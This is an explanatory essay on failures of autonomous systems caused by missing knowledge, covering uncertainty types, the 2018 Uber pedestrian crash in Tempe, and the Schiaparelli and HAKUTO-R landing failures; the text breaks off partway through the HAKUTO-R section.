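# Failures of Autonomous Systems from Missing Knowledge, and Why Testing and Formal Verification Miss Them

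## What it means for a machine to fail from missing knowledge

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself how to achieve the goals people give it. Examples include driverless cars, planetary landers, delivery robots and many software agents. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) excludes welding robots on assembly lines because the factory controls their surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything they will do.

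Some failures of autonomous systems come from chance, such as a connector working loose or a sensor returning a bad reading. Others come from a gap in knowledge. The designers may not have thought of a situation, the training data may not have contained it, or the system's model of the world may have had the physics wrong. A system with such a gap can pass all its tests, and even be mathematically proven correct, and still fail when it encounters something its makers left out. Engineers and statisticians discuss the difference between chance and missing knowledge under the heading of uncertainty.

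### Three kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, "dice"; usually "aleatoric" in machine learning) is uncertainty due to chance. It remains even when someone understands the process completely, just as knowing that a die is fair does not help anyone predict the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates both with a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatory. If she puts the chance at 20% based on very little data, her uncertainty about the 20% estimate is epistemic.

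Ontological uncertainty is missing knowledge about things for which the model has no variable. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain it with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer treats both planets as points and computes their orbits from Newton's laws. If the planets are lumpy, the predictions will be slightly off. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the astronomer can reduce it by finding out how the mass is distributed. But if there is a third planet that nobody has seen, better data on the two known planets will not correct the predictions. The astronomer has to build a new model, because the current one has no place for a third body.

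Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, count ontological uncertainty as a separate kind because it calls for different remedies. But it is still a lack of knowledge, so one can equally regard it as an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, while ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct. They add that the degree of surprise at a new observation helps to tell the two apart. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an introduction from a German research institute, describes a similar gradation, from gaps that people are aware of, through gaps they are unaware of, to gaps they have no means of becoming aware of.

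### Three forms of missing knowledge

In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies of machines in which software controls physical equipment. They trace epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to missing knowledge, to incomplete requirements, insufficient training data, simplified models and unknown parameters. A small robot that delivers groceries along city pavements could have all four problems.

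A *neglected situation* is one the designers did not consider, so no requirement, rule or test covers it. Suppose the robot's route crosses a canal on a drawbridge, which the map lists as a footpath. The robot has rules for kerbs, dogs and traffic lights but none for pavement that begins to rise, so when the bridge opens for a barge, the robot stays on it.

A *missing training example* is a kind of input that is absent, or nearly absent, from a learned system's training data. The robot recognises pedestrians with a neural network trained on a million street photographs, almost none of which shows two people carrying a mattress. The network labels the mattress as a parked object. The robot gives way to people but steers around objects, so it tries to go around the mattress and drives into the legs of the person at the back.

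*Incorrect dynamic knowledge* is a false belief about how the world or the system itself changes over time or responds to actions. The robot's planner uses a stopping distance of half a metre, which the engineers measured on dry paving with an empty hold. The robot needs two metres when it goes downhill over wet leaves carrying twelve bottles of water. This is an ordinary kind of assumption. Khan and colleagues mention drone designers who assume standard-day conditions and developers of autonomous vehicles who use idealised values for road friction.

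These gaps are in different places, so they need different repairs. The drawbridge needs a new requirement, the mattress needs new photographs, and the braking distance needs a better model. A gap can also be ontological, meaning that the system has no variable for what it is missing. More measurements will correct a planner that has the wrong value for friction, but a planner with no friction variable will treat each slide on wet leaves as a chance event.

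Machines also have difficulty locating gaps in their own knowledge of dynamics. A robot that finds itself thirty centimetres from where it expected to be may have misjudged its position, or its wheels may not be gripping as its model assumes. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) describes the resulting deadlock, in which the robot needs a reliable estimate of either position or grip to work out the other. The broader problem of how a robot could notice that its current model omits something consequential is still open, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) lists it as a direction for research. Its example is a robot told to move a book from a table to a sofa. Identifying those three objects is enough to understand the request, but carrying it out may also depend on an object that blocks the grasp, which there is no reason to include in a description of the request.

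### A coin of unknown bias

A standard formula of probability theory, the law of total variance, separates chance from missing knowledge inside a model:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta])$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome someone wants to predict and $\theta$ is a quantity they do not know. $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)$ is the spread that would remain in the outcome if $\theta$ were known, and its average over the possible values of $\theta$ is the aleatory term, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)]$. $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]$ is the best prediction for a given $\theta$, and its variance across the possible values of $\theta$ is the epistemic term, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta])$.

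Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $\theta$, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a toss with known $\theta$ has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, which averages $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ over the interval. The best prediction for a known $\theta$ is $\theta$ itself, which has variance $1/12$. The total variance is $1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4$, the same as for a fair coin, so someone asked only about the next toss cannot distinguish the two coins.

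After 100 tosses of the coin with 50 heads, the epistemic term has fallen from about 0.083 to 0.0024, while the aleatory term has risen from 0.167 to 0.248. The total is still 0.25, but nearly all of it now comes from chance, so further tosses will not make the next one easier to predict.

Now suppose the coin is fair, but on one toss in ten, at random, somebody swaps it for a coin with two heads. The model assumes a single coin with a fixed bias. Heads come up with frequency $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$, so after many thousands of tosses the estimate of $\theta$ settles near 0.55, the aleatory term settles near $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$ and the epistemic term shrinks almost to zero. Neither term reflects the swap. The tiny epistemic term suggests that there is almost nothing left to learn, even though every toss has either a 50% or a 100% chance of heads, never 55%.

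An analyst who knew of the swap could add a variable for the coin in play and run the formula again. The total would still be 0.2475, with 0.225 due to chance and 0.0225 due to not knowing which coin is in play. Without that variable, the 0.0225 is included in the aleatory term, as if it were due to chance.

The same thing happens with trained models. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) splits a model's expected squared error into noise, variance and squared bias. Variance is how much predictions change when the model is retrained on a different sample or from a different random start. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and common estimates of epistemic uncertainty largely miss it. The researchers showed this in a simulation with a known true curve, training networks on 20 resampled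 datasets with 10 random starts each. Where the curve was complicated and data were scarce, the predictions stayed well away from the truth while the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell as the datasets grew.

Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that a model's error bars do not reflect what the model leaves out. He retells an old philosophers' story about a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident each day that it will be fed the next. Its confidence is highest on the morning before the holiday. The turkey has made no statistical mistake, but its records contain no category for slaughter.

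### Random failures and recurring failures

For testers, the practical difference is whether repeating a trial can reveal the failure. A random failure occurs in a fraction of identical trials, so enough repetition will probably reveal it. Engineers describe a component's life by a probability distribution over its time to failure, as Pinto (2023) explains in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, and combine such distributions to find how often a whole system will break down. If a loose connector stops the delivery robot on one street crossing in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one stop in $n$ crossings is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 63% after a thousand crossings and 95% after three thousand.

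A failure from missing knowledge recurs whenever its trigger does. If the loaded robot overshoots on wet leaves today, it will overshoot there tomorrow. It stops in time on dry paving, so a million tests there would all succeed without showing how it behaves on leaves. Its failure rate in service depends on how often leaves, slope and load occur together in the city, which the tests did not measure. Pinto similarly distinguishes component failures, which have a statistical description, from errors in building hardware or software, which have no such description.

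*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which more observations of a familiar situation do not reduce epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge, about an unfamiliar one. In the familiar situation, the outcome is a fair coin flip. In the unfamiliar one, the outcome equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that never changes. All the data come from the familiar situation and carry no information about the hidden bit, so the uncertainty about the unfamiliar situation stays at one bit after any number of observations. A single observation from the unfamiliar situation removes it entirely. In a second example, which uses a standard statistical model for smooth curves, each further observation from the familiar region slightly increases the epistemic uncertainty.

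Actual tests usually fall in between, because the trigger turns up now and then. According to Young, if the unfamiliar situation makes up a share $\eta$ of the data, $n$ observations achieve practically nothing unless $\eta$ is around $1/n$ or more. Suppose the robot meets a mattress on one crossing in 10,000. A thousand test crossings then have about a 10% chance of including a mattress. If the robots later make a million crossings a year, they will meet about a hundred mattresses a year.

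Missing knowledge also undermines duplication, a common defence against random failure. Two independent components that each fail half the time will fail together a quarter of the time. If the components instead behave like two tosses of the coin of unknown bias, with heads meaning failure, each still fails with probability 1/2, but both fail with probability 1/3, the average of $\theta^2$ over the interval. Both tosses depend on the same unknown bias, so a head on one makes a head on the other more likely.

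Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, stress that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it as chance may overlook the dependence. Boeing guarded against one version of this problem in the 777, whose redundant flight-control computers, Pinto recounts, use different processors, programming languages and compilers. The robots in a delivery fleet all run the same software with the same half-metre assumption, and they all encounter falling leaves in the same week, so they can all fail together.

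### The dispute over the distinction

One objection to this scheme usually starts from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label would then reflect the modeller's decision rather than a property of the world. Even a coin toss is random only in a model that leaves out the coin's speed and spin. Weather is also hard to classify. Khan and colleagues count variable weather as aleatory, but as epistemic when engineers have modelled it badly or tested it too little. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, find both kinds mixed in the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from a limited record, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain.

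Machine-learning researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty in several ways that contradict one another. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review on the ICLR conference blog, gives the example of a learner that has narrowed a coin's bias down to exactly two values, 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty is defined by how much the candidate values disagree, it is as large as it can be, because the two make opposite predictions. (The variance formula gives the same result. With equal weight on each value, it assigns the whole variance of 1/4 to the epistemic term.) If epistemic uncertainty is defined by the number of candidates remaining, it is close to zero.

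In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) conclude that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have too many meanings. For instance, researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, and the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited data, and these three quantities can differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead start from a decision and the loss that results from getting it wrong. They measure uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects, and define its reducible part as whatever would go away under a stated learning method and a stated policy for gathering new data.

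Much of this objection is correct. No test can establish that an uncertainty is aleatory independently of any model, and in the two-headed coin example, adding a variable is enough to reclassify the same 0.0225. But the practical question remains, and the objection makes it more precise in one respect. Bickford Smith and colleagues tie reducibility to a policy for gathering data, and Young likewise treats it as a property of an uncertainty together with a source of data. Given a stated model and test programme, there is a definite answer to whether more of the same testing would reveal a particular gap, and for leaves on dry paving the answer is no. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still find the two categories useful because they show which uncertainties an engineer could hope to reduce.

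The loaded robot will keep sliding on wet leaves whether its engineers attribute the slides to chance or to missing knowledge. But their model affects whether anyone recognises that the same failure is recurring. An engineer whose logs do not record the state of the ground will see a robot that overshoots on a few percent of its stops for no apparent reason, and may well treat this as a random fault and fit a second brake.

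### Testing, simulation, formal verification and assurance cases

Verification is the general name for finding out whether a system meets its requirements. Several methods serve this end, and most projects combine them.

*Testing* means running the system and comparing its behavior with its requirements. It has the advantage of subjecting the real machine to real physics, including physics that nobody wrote down. But testers still choose the conditions, normally from the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Leahy and colleagues note that autonomous systems face too many different situations for anyone to test them all.

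In a *simulation*, the system or a model of it runs in an artificial environment inside a computer. Engineers can stage millions of encounters this way, including ones too dangerous to arrange on a street. But the environment contains only what its programmers put into it, so if they include no leaves on the pavement, the simulation won't show the robot sliding on them. Leahy and colleagues observe that nobody can model an aspect of the world that nobody knows about.

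*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property, given stated assumptions. An engineer might prove that the delivery robot never touches a stationary pedestrian, given that it detects every pedestrian at two metres and stops within half a metre. Such a proof covers every combination of speed and position, which no number of tests could do. It applies to the street as far as the two assumptions hold there. The property can also be hard to write down. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) remark in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise precisely, while the system's pixel and sensor inputs have no meaning that a proof could use.

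An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports those with test results, proofs and analyses. The main claim concerns *residual risk*, the risk left after the engineers have dealt with all known hazards. *Acceptable* is a social standard as much as a technical one; *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) cites the definition in a road-vehicle standard, which refers to society's moral concepts. Some methods also have reviewers attack the argument by listing "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts about uncertainty into epistemic, aleatoric and ontological ones and phrases each defeater as an exception. For example, the ground station will control the drone within the transmitter's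 range *unless* somebody jams the radio. An ontological defeater has the same form but covers a risk that nobody has yet identified, so reviewers can allow for such a risk without being able to describe it.

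## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian the design had not considered

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing between intersections, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting and a 45 mph speed limit.

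The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* focuses on the software. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her. But the software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was already in the car's lane.

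### From detection to impact

The car had eight radars, a ring of cameras, and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The radar detected the woman at about 350 feet, when she was ten feet out from the central median, and the lidar followed 0.4 seconds later. In the camera recordings she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar do not depend on street lighting.

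The software sorted every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
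| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

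At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds, with about 70 feet left, the car no longer had room to do so, and the software registered an emergency.

### How the software predicted movement

Each prediction combined an object's tracking history with a goal, which was whatever objects of that class typically do. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

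The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had previously detected the object. The software could still use measured velocity to predict a path across the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after each change the software treated the woman as stationary again. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software applied the goal for that class and predicted a vehicle or bicycle heading north in the left lane. She stepped into that lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was in the next one when the car hit her. The data showed her sideways movement, but the software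 discarded it several times in four seconds.

The missing goal was only part of the problem, because giving pedestrians the goal of crossing would not have helped with an object that the software classified as a bicycle. The NTSB lists three reasons for the wrong prediction: the software did not identify her as a pedestrian, it did not use the history of reclassified objects, and it had no goal for jaywalkers.

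It is less clear why the software never identified her. Investigators attribute this in one passage to the absence of a crosswalk, which would make it another effect of the same omission. In another, they call object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. A person walking beside a bicycle also falls between two of the four classes, so the classifier's training data may have included too few such people. That would be a gap in addition to the neglected situation, but neither document describes the training data.

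### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had been worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

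Such a delay is a reasonable defence against random error, because a spurious reading often disappears within a second, but it doesn't help with an error that comes from the design. In Tempe, the car travelled about 60 feet during the delay, and the woman was still in front of it.

After the delay, the software would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision, so removing the delay alone would have produced an earlier alarm but no hard braking. The limit on jerk was especially restrictive because, at 5 metres per second cubed, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, longer than the car had left. The alarm sounded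 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and did not depend on Uber's list of goals, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with the factory system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy and a bicycle. A standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down substantially.

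### The operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

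This finding is compatible with the account of the software, because Uber's design relied on the operator in any emergency that exceeded its braking limits. The crash therefore took both a gap in the software and a lapse by the operator. People are bad at supervising automation, and investigators cited research suggesting that they get worse at it as the automation fails less often. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode along to record events, but Uber then merged the two roles. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom reviewed the footage.

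The Board also listed the woman's decision to cross there as a contributing factor, and found that methamphetamine in her blood had probably impaired her. Another factor was Arizona's weak oversight of testing. State bodies told investigators they had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

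### Why tests based on requirements miss a missing requirement

A requirement-based test starts from a requirement such as "the car yields to pedestrians at crosswalks". Testers turn it into scenarios, with one pedestrian or several, by day or at night, and decide what counts as a pass. If no requirement mentions people who cross elsewhere, testers have no reason to stage such a crossing and no standard for judging the result. They can still report complete coverage, because they have tested every requirement they were given. Repeating the tests, on a track or in a simulator, only checks the same requirements again.

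Before the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had recommended 28 "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, which Waymo's *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) reproduces. Two of them mention pedestrians. The car should yield to them at intersections and crosswalks, and keep a safe distance from them at the side of the road. A car could pass tests of both without ever encountering a person in the middle of a block.

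A thorough tester might have derived the missing case from another item, to follow state driving laws. Arizona requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway. But it also requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, so someone working from the right-of-way rules could just as easily have assumed the pedestrian would wait.

Waymo, a rival developer, listed 19 further competencies that it tested, including detecting and responding to pedestrians in the road who are not at an intersection or crosswalk. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported on the list on 12 October 2017, five months before the crash. Nothing in the NTSB's findings indicates that Uber based its tests on the federal list, so the comparison is only an illustration. It does show that at least one company had already published the missing requirement.

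Driving on public roads can avoid this limitation, because real streets contain situations that nobody listed. Uber's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. But a road test reveals a gap only if somebody recognises the car's behaviour as wrong. Uber's operators could log three types of event on a tablet, one of which was an unusual action by the system, such as a wrong reaction to a situation it should have been able to handle. A poor reaction to a jaywalker fits that example only if the operator thinks the software is supposed to handle jaywalkers.

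Most jaywalkers presumably wait for a gap in traffic, so a car that fails to predict their path will usually drive past them without incident. Uber's records contained 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

### What Uber's safety organisation covered

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, including a technical System Safety team. But according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, it had no operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Uber had rules on phones, seat belts, driving hours and drug testing, but enforced some of them only sporadically.

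The division also had formal track tests and offline tests, which ran without a car on the road. After the crash, an internal audit recommended that Uber "consistently require" software to pass both before road testing, which implies that Uber had not always done so. Stricter enforcement would have been an improvement, but it would not have added jaywalking pedestrians to either set of tests.

The missing safety plan is more relevant to the gap. A risk assessment starts from possible accidents and works back to their causes, whereas a requirement-based test starts from what the system is supposed to do. Anyone listing the ways a car could kill somebody on a city street at 45 mph would soon have included a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Uber could then have changed the software, lowered the speed or kept the second employee in the car. Its restrictions on testing in Tempe covered speed,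 type of road, weather and road surface, but investigators describe none that concerned pedestrians.

### The revised software

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross, and so that it kept an object's history when the object's class changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision. It raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which cut the time to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active.

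At the NTSB's request, Uber simulated the crash with the September 2018 version of its software, using the original sensor data. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started to brake more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

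This result suggests that the fault was in the design, since the same sensors had supplied enough information for a correct response. It does not separate the effects of the individual changes, and the new version contained other changes as well. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a scene its engineers already knew. By then someone had written the requirement, so this was a case that requirement-based testing handles well.

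### Negligence or missing knowledge

One could object that Uber was simply negligent, since everybody knows that people jaywalk. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

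Uber knew about jaywalkers and trained its operators to watch for them. The training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, so the company had the equipment for the missing test.

The objection is right as a criticism of the company. The NTSB likewise found that Uber had failed to manage an "anticipated safety risk". Jaywalking is so common, and so often fatal, that Uber had little excuse for the omission, although hindsight makes it look a little easier to avoid than it was. The list of things every driver knows is very long, and any of them would seem obvious after a crash. Waymo's extra competencies, for example, include handling animals, school buses, faded road markings and cars parking in the roadway.

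It is also unclear whether Uber's engineers forgot about jaywalkers or postponed handling them. The system was still in development, and Uber expected its operators to make up for the system's limitations. If the engineers postponed this, they made a decision about risk, and it was a bad one given how little Uber did to keep its operators attentive.

Either way, the car could not use the knowledge, because what a company teaches its drivers has no effect on its software until somebody turns it into a requirement, a line of code or a training example. A test suite built from the requirements will miss a situation that the company covers in its training course but leaves out of the requirements, just as it will miss one that nobody has thought of. The NTSB describes one of Uber's later changes as including jaywalking "as a variable". The software therefore had something close to an ontological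 gap, a missing variable, even though the people who built it knew about jaywalking.

This distinction matters most when engineers try to find such gaps in advance. If nobody knows of a situation, searching existing documents will not reveal it. Engineers have to wait for new experience, or add safeguards that work without identifying the situation, such as braking for any object moving into the car's path. If people know of the situation but the design omits it, engineers can find the gap more easily by reading accident statistics and competitors' test lists, or by asking operators what they meet on the road. At Uber, they could have compared the operators' training, which covered jaywalkers as well as people on crosswalks, with the software's list of pedestrian goals, which covered only people near crosswalks.

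## Two failed landings, on Mars and the Moon

Carmakers can check a simulator against a test track, but engineers landing a spacecraft on another world cannot test the whole descent, so they depend much more on simulation. The European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016, and HAKUTO-R Mission 1, from the Tokyo company ispace, crashed on the Moon in 2023. Both teams had simulated the landing many times. Investigators attributed neither crash to a broken part. In both descents an instrument measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software misused the measurement because of something its designers had not expected.

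### Schiaparelli's descent

Schiaparelli was built to test landing technology for a rover mission then planned for 2020. It was supposed to slow down behind a heat shield, open a 12-metre parachute at about twice the speed of sound, measure its altitude by radar, drop the parachute and brake with nine thrusters. It reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and crashed. An inquiry board chaired by ESA's inspector general published its findings in *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

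The lander calculated which way it was pointing by adding up its own rotation. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured how fast it was turning, and the guidance software multiplied that rate by the elapsed time, so half a second at 90 degrees per second counted as a turn of 45 degrees. An error in this sum remains until another measurement corrects it.

The parachute opened on time at Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, and the lander began to swing beneath it about two and a half times a second. Shortly after the parachute's strongest pull, the lander was turning faster than the IMU could measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) puts the limit at about 187.5 degrees per second and reports that the saturation lasted one second. While the IMU's saturation flag was set, the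 software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the limit. That would have turned it 187.5 degrees in one second, but the lander was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, or almost upside down.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally for more than a minute. The error became dangerous when the radar came on. A radar measures the distance $s$ along its beam, and the software converted this to an altitude $h$ using the angle $\alpha$ between the beam and the vertical:

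$$h = s\cos\alpha$$

In one reading that Aboudan and colleagues list, the radar measured 4,764 metres while the lander was tilted by less than 5 degrees, so its altitude was about 4,750 metres. If $\alpha$ is 165 degrees instead, the cosine is −0.966 and the same reading gives an altitude of −4,600 metres. (The software's exact figure also depended on the direction of the real tilt.)

The software compared the radar data with its IMU-based estimates, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so the software then used the radar data anyway, still combined with the wrong orientation. The software was programmed to drop the parachute below a certain altitude, and a negative altitude met that condition.

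The thrusters then fired for three seconds instead of thirty. The software switched them off when the lander's estimated energy, a combination of altitude and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. This happened at once because the estimated altitude was −3.6 kilometres. By a rough calculation, that altitude contributed about −13,000 joules of potential energy per kilogram, which more than offset the 3,200 joules or so of kinetic energy at 80 metres per second. The lander was actually about 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) recounts that the lander had already switched on its surface systems as if it had landed.

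### How the parachute model set the limits for the sensor

The board first considered whether the IMU had malfunctioned, but further tests showed that it worked normally under high angular acceleration and sudden jolts. The lander's accelerometers sat away from its centre of gravity, so they also registered rotation, and their data agreed with the IMU's. The fast swing was therefore real, and the board concluded that engineers should have expected it.

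The simulator had not predicted it because its model of the parachute was too simple. The model left out how a canopy's area grows and shrinks at supersonic speeds, which makes its pull on the lander fluctuate. The board calculated that this effect alone could explain the high rotation rates. The model also calculated the parachute's position at the start of inflation from the lander's orientation when the parachute was fired, which contradicted NASA's experience. In the terms used earlier, this was incorrect dynamic knowledge.

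Before the flight, some descents simulated with the parachute model produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second. The IMU's limit was 25% higher than that, so the engineers assumed it would not saturate. Tolker-Nielsen reports that they did not consider saturation a "feared event", a failure they had to plan for, and that the lander's guidance design did not handle it.

As a result, nobody checked how long the saturation flag stayed on. The engineers believed it was 15 milliseconds, during which the software would have added less than 3 degrees of false rotation. Nobody recorded the actual duration when the unit was delivered, and nobody tested the unit under saturation afterwards. The specification did not fully define how to handle the direction of a saturated rotation, and the software got the sign wrong. The sign error did not affect the outcome, but it suggests that the case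 had received little attention.

According to the board, the lander would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds. In that case nobody would have had much reason to question the parachute model, on which the 2020 mission's model was based.

NASA already had the missing knowledge. After the crash, JPL simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with its own, more detailed model, and a significant number of runs exceeded the IMU's limit. NASA had years of wind-tunnel and flight data on such parachutes, and its engineers had described their models in a 2013 paper. The European team had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of its parachute, but the board found that the test would not have helped. The parachute would have been moving slower than sound, and the fluctuations become severe only around Mach 2.

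### HAKUTO-R and the crater rim

HAKUTO-R Mission 1 began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japan time. The lander estimated its altitude from its own motion and also measured it with a laser rangefinder. The two figures matched at first, SpaceNews reported from ispace's briefing. But when the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about three kilometres, and the laser reading rose by the same amount.

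The software filtered out altitude readings that were too far from its own estimate, so it classified the sudden rise as a sensor fault and stopped using the laser. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had chosen this design "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure".

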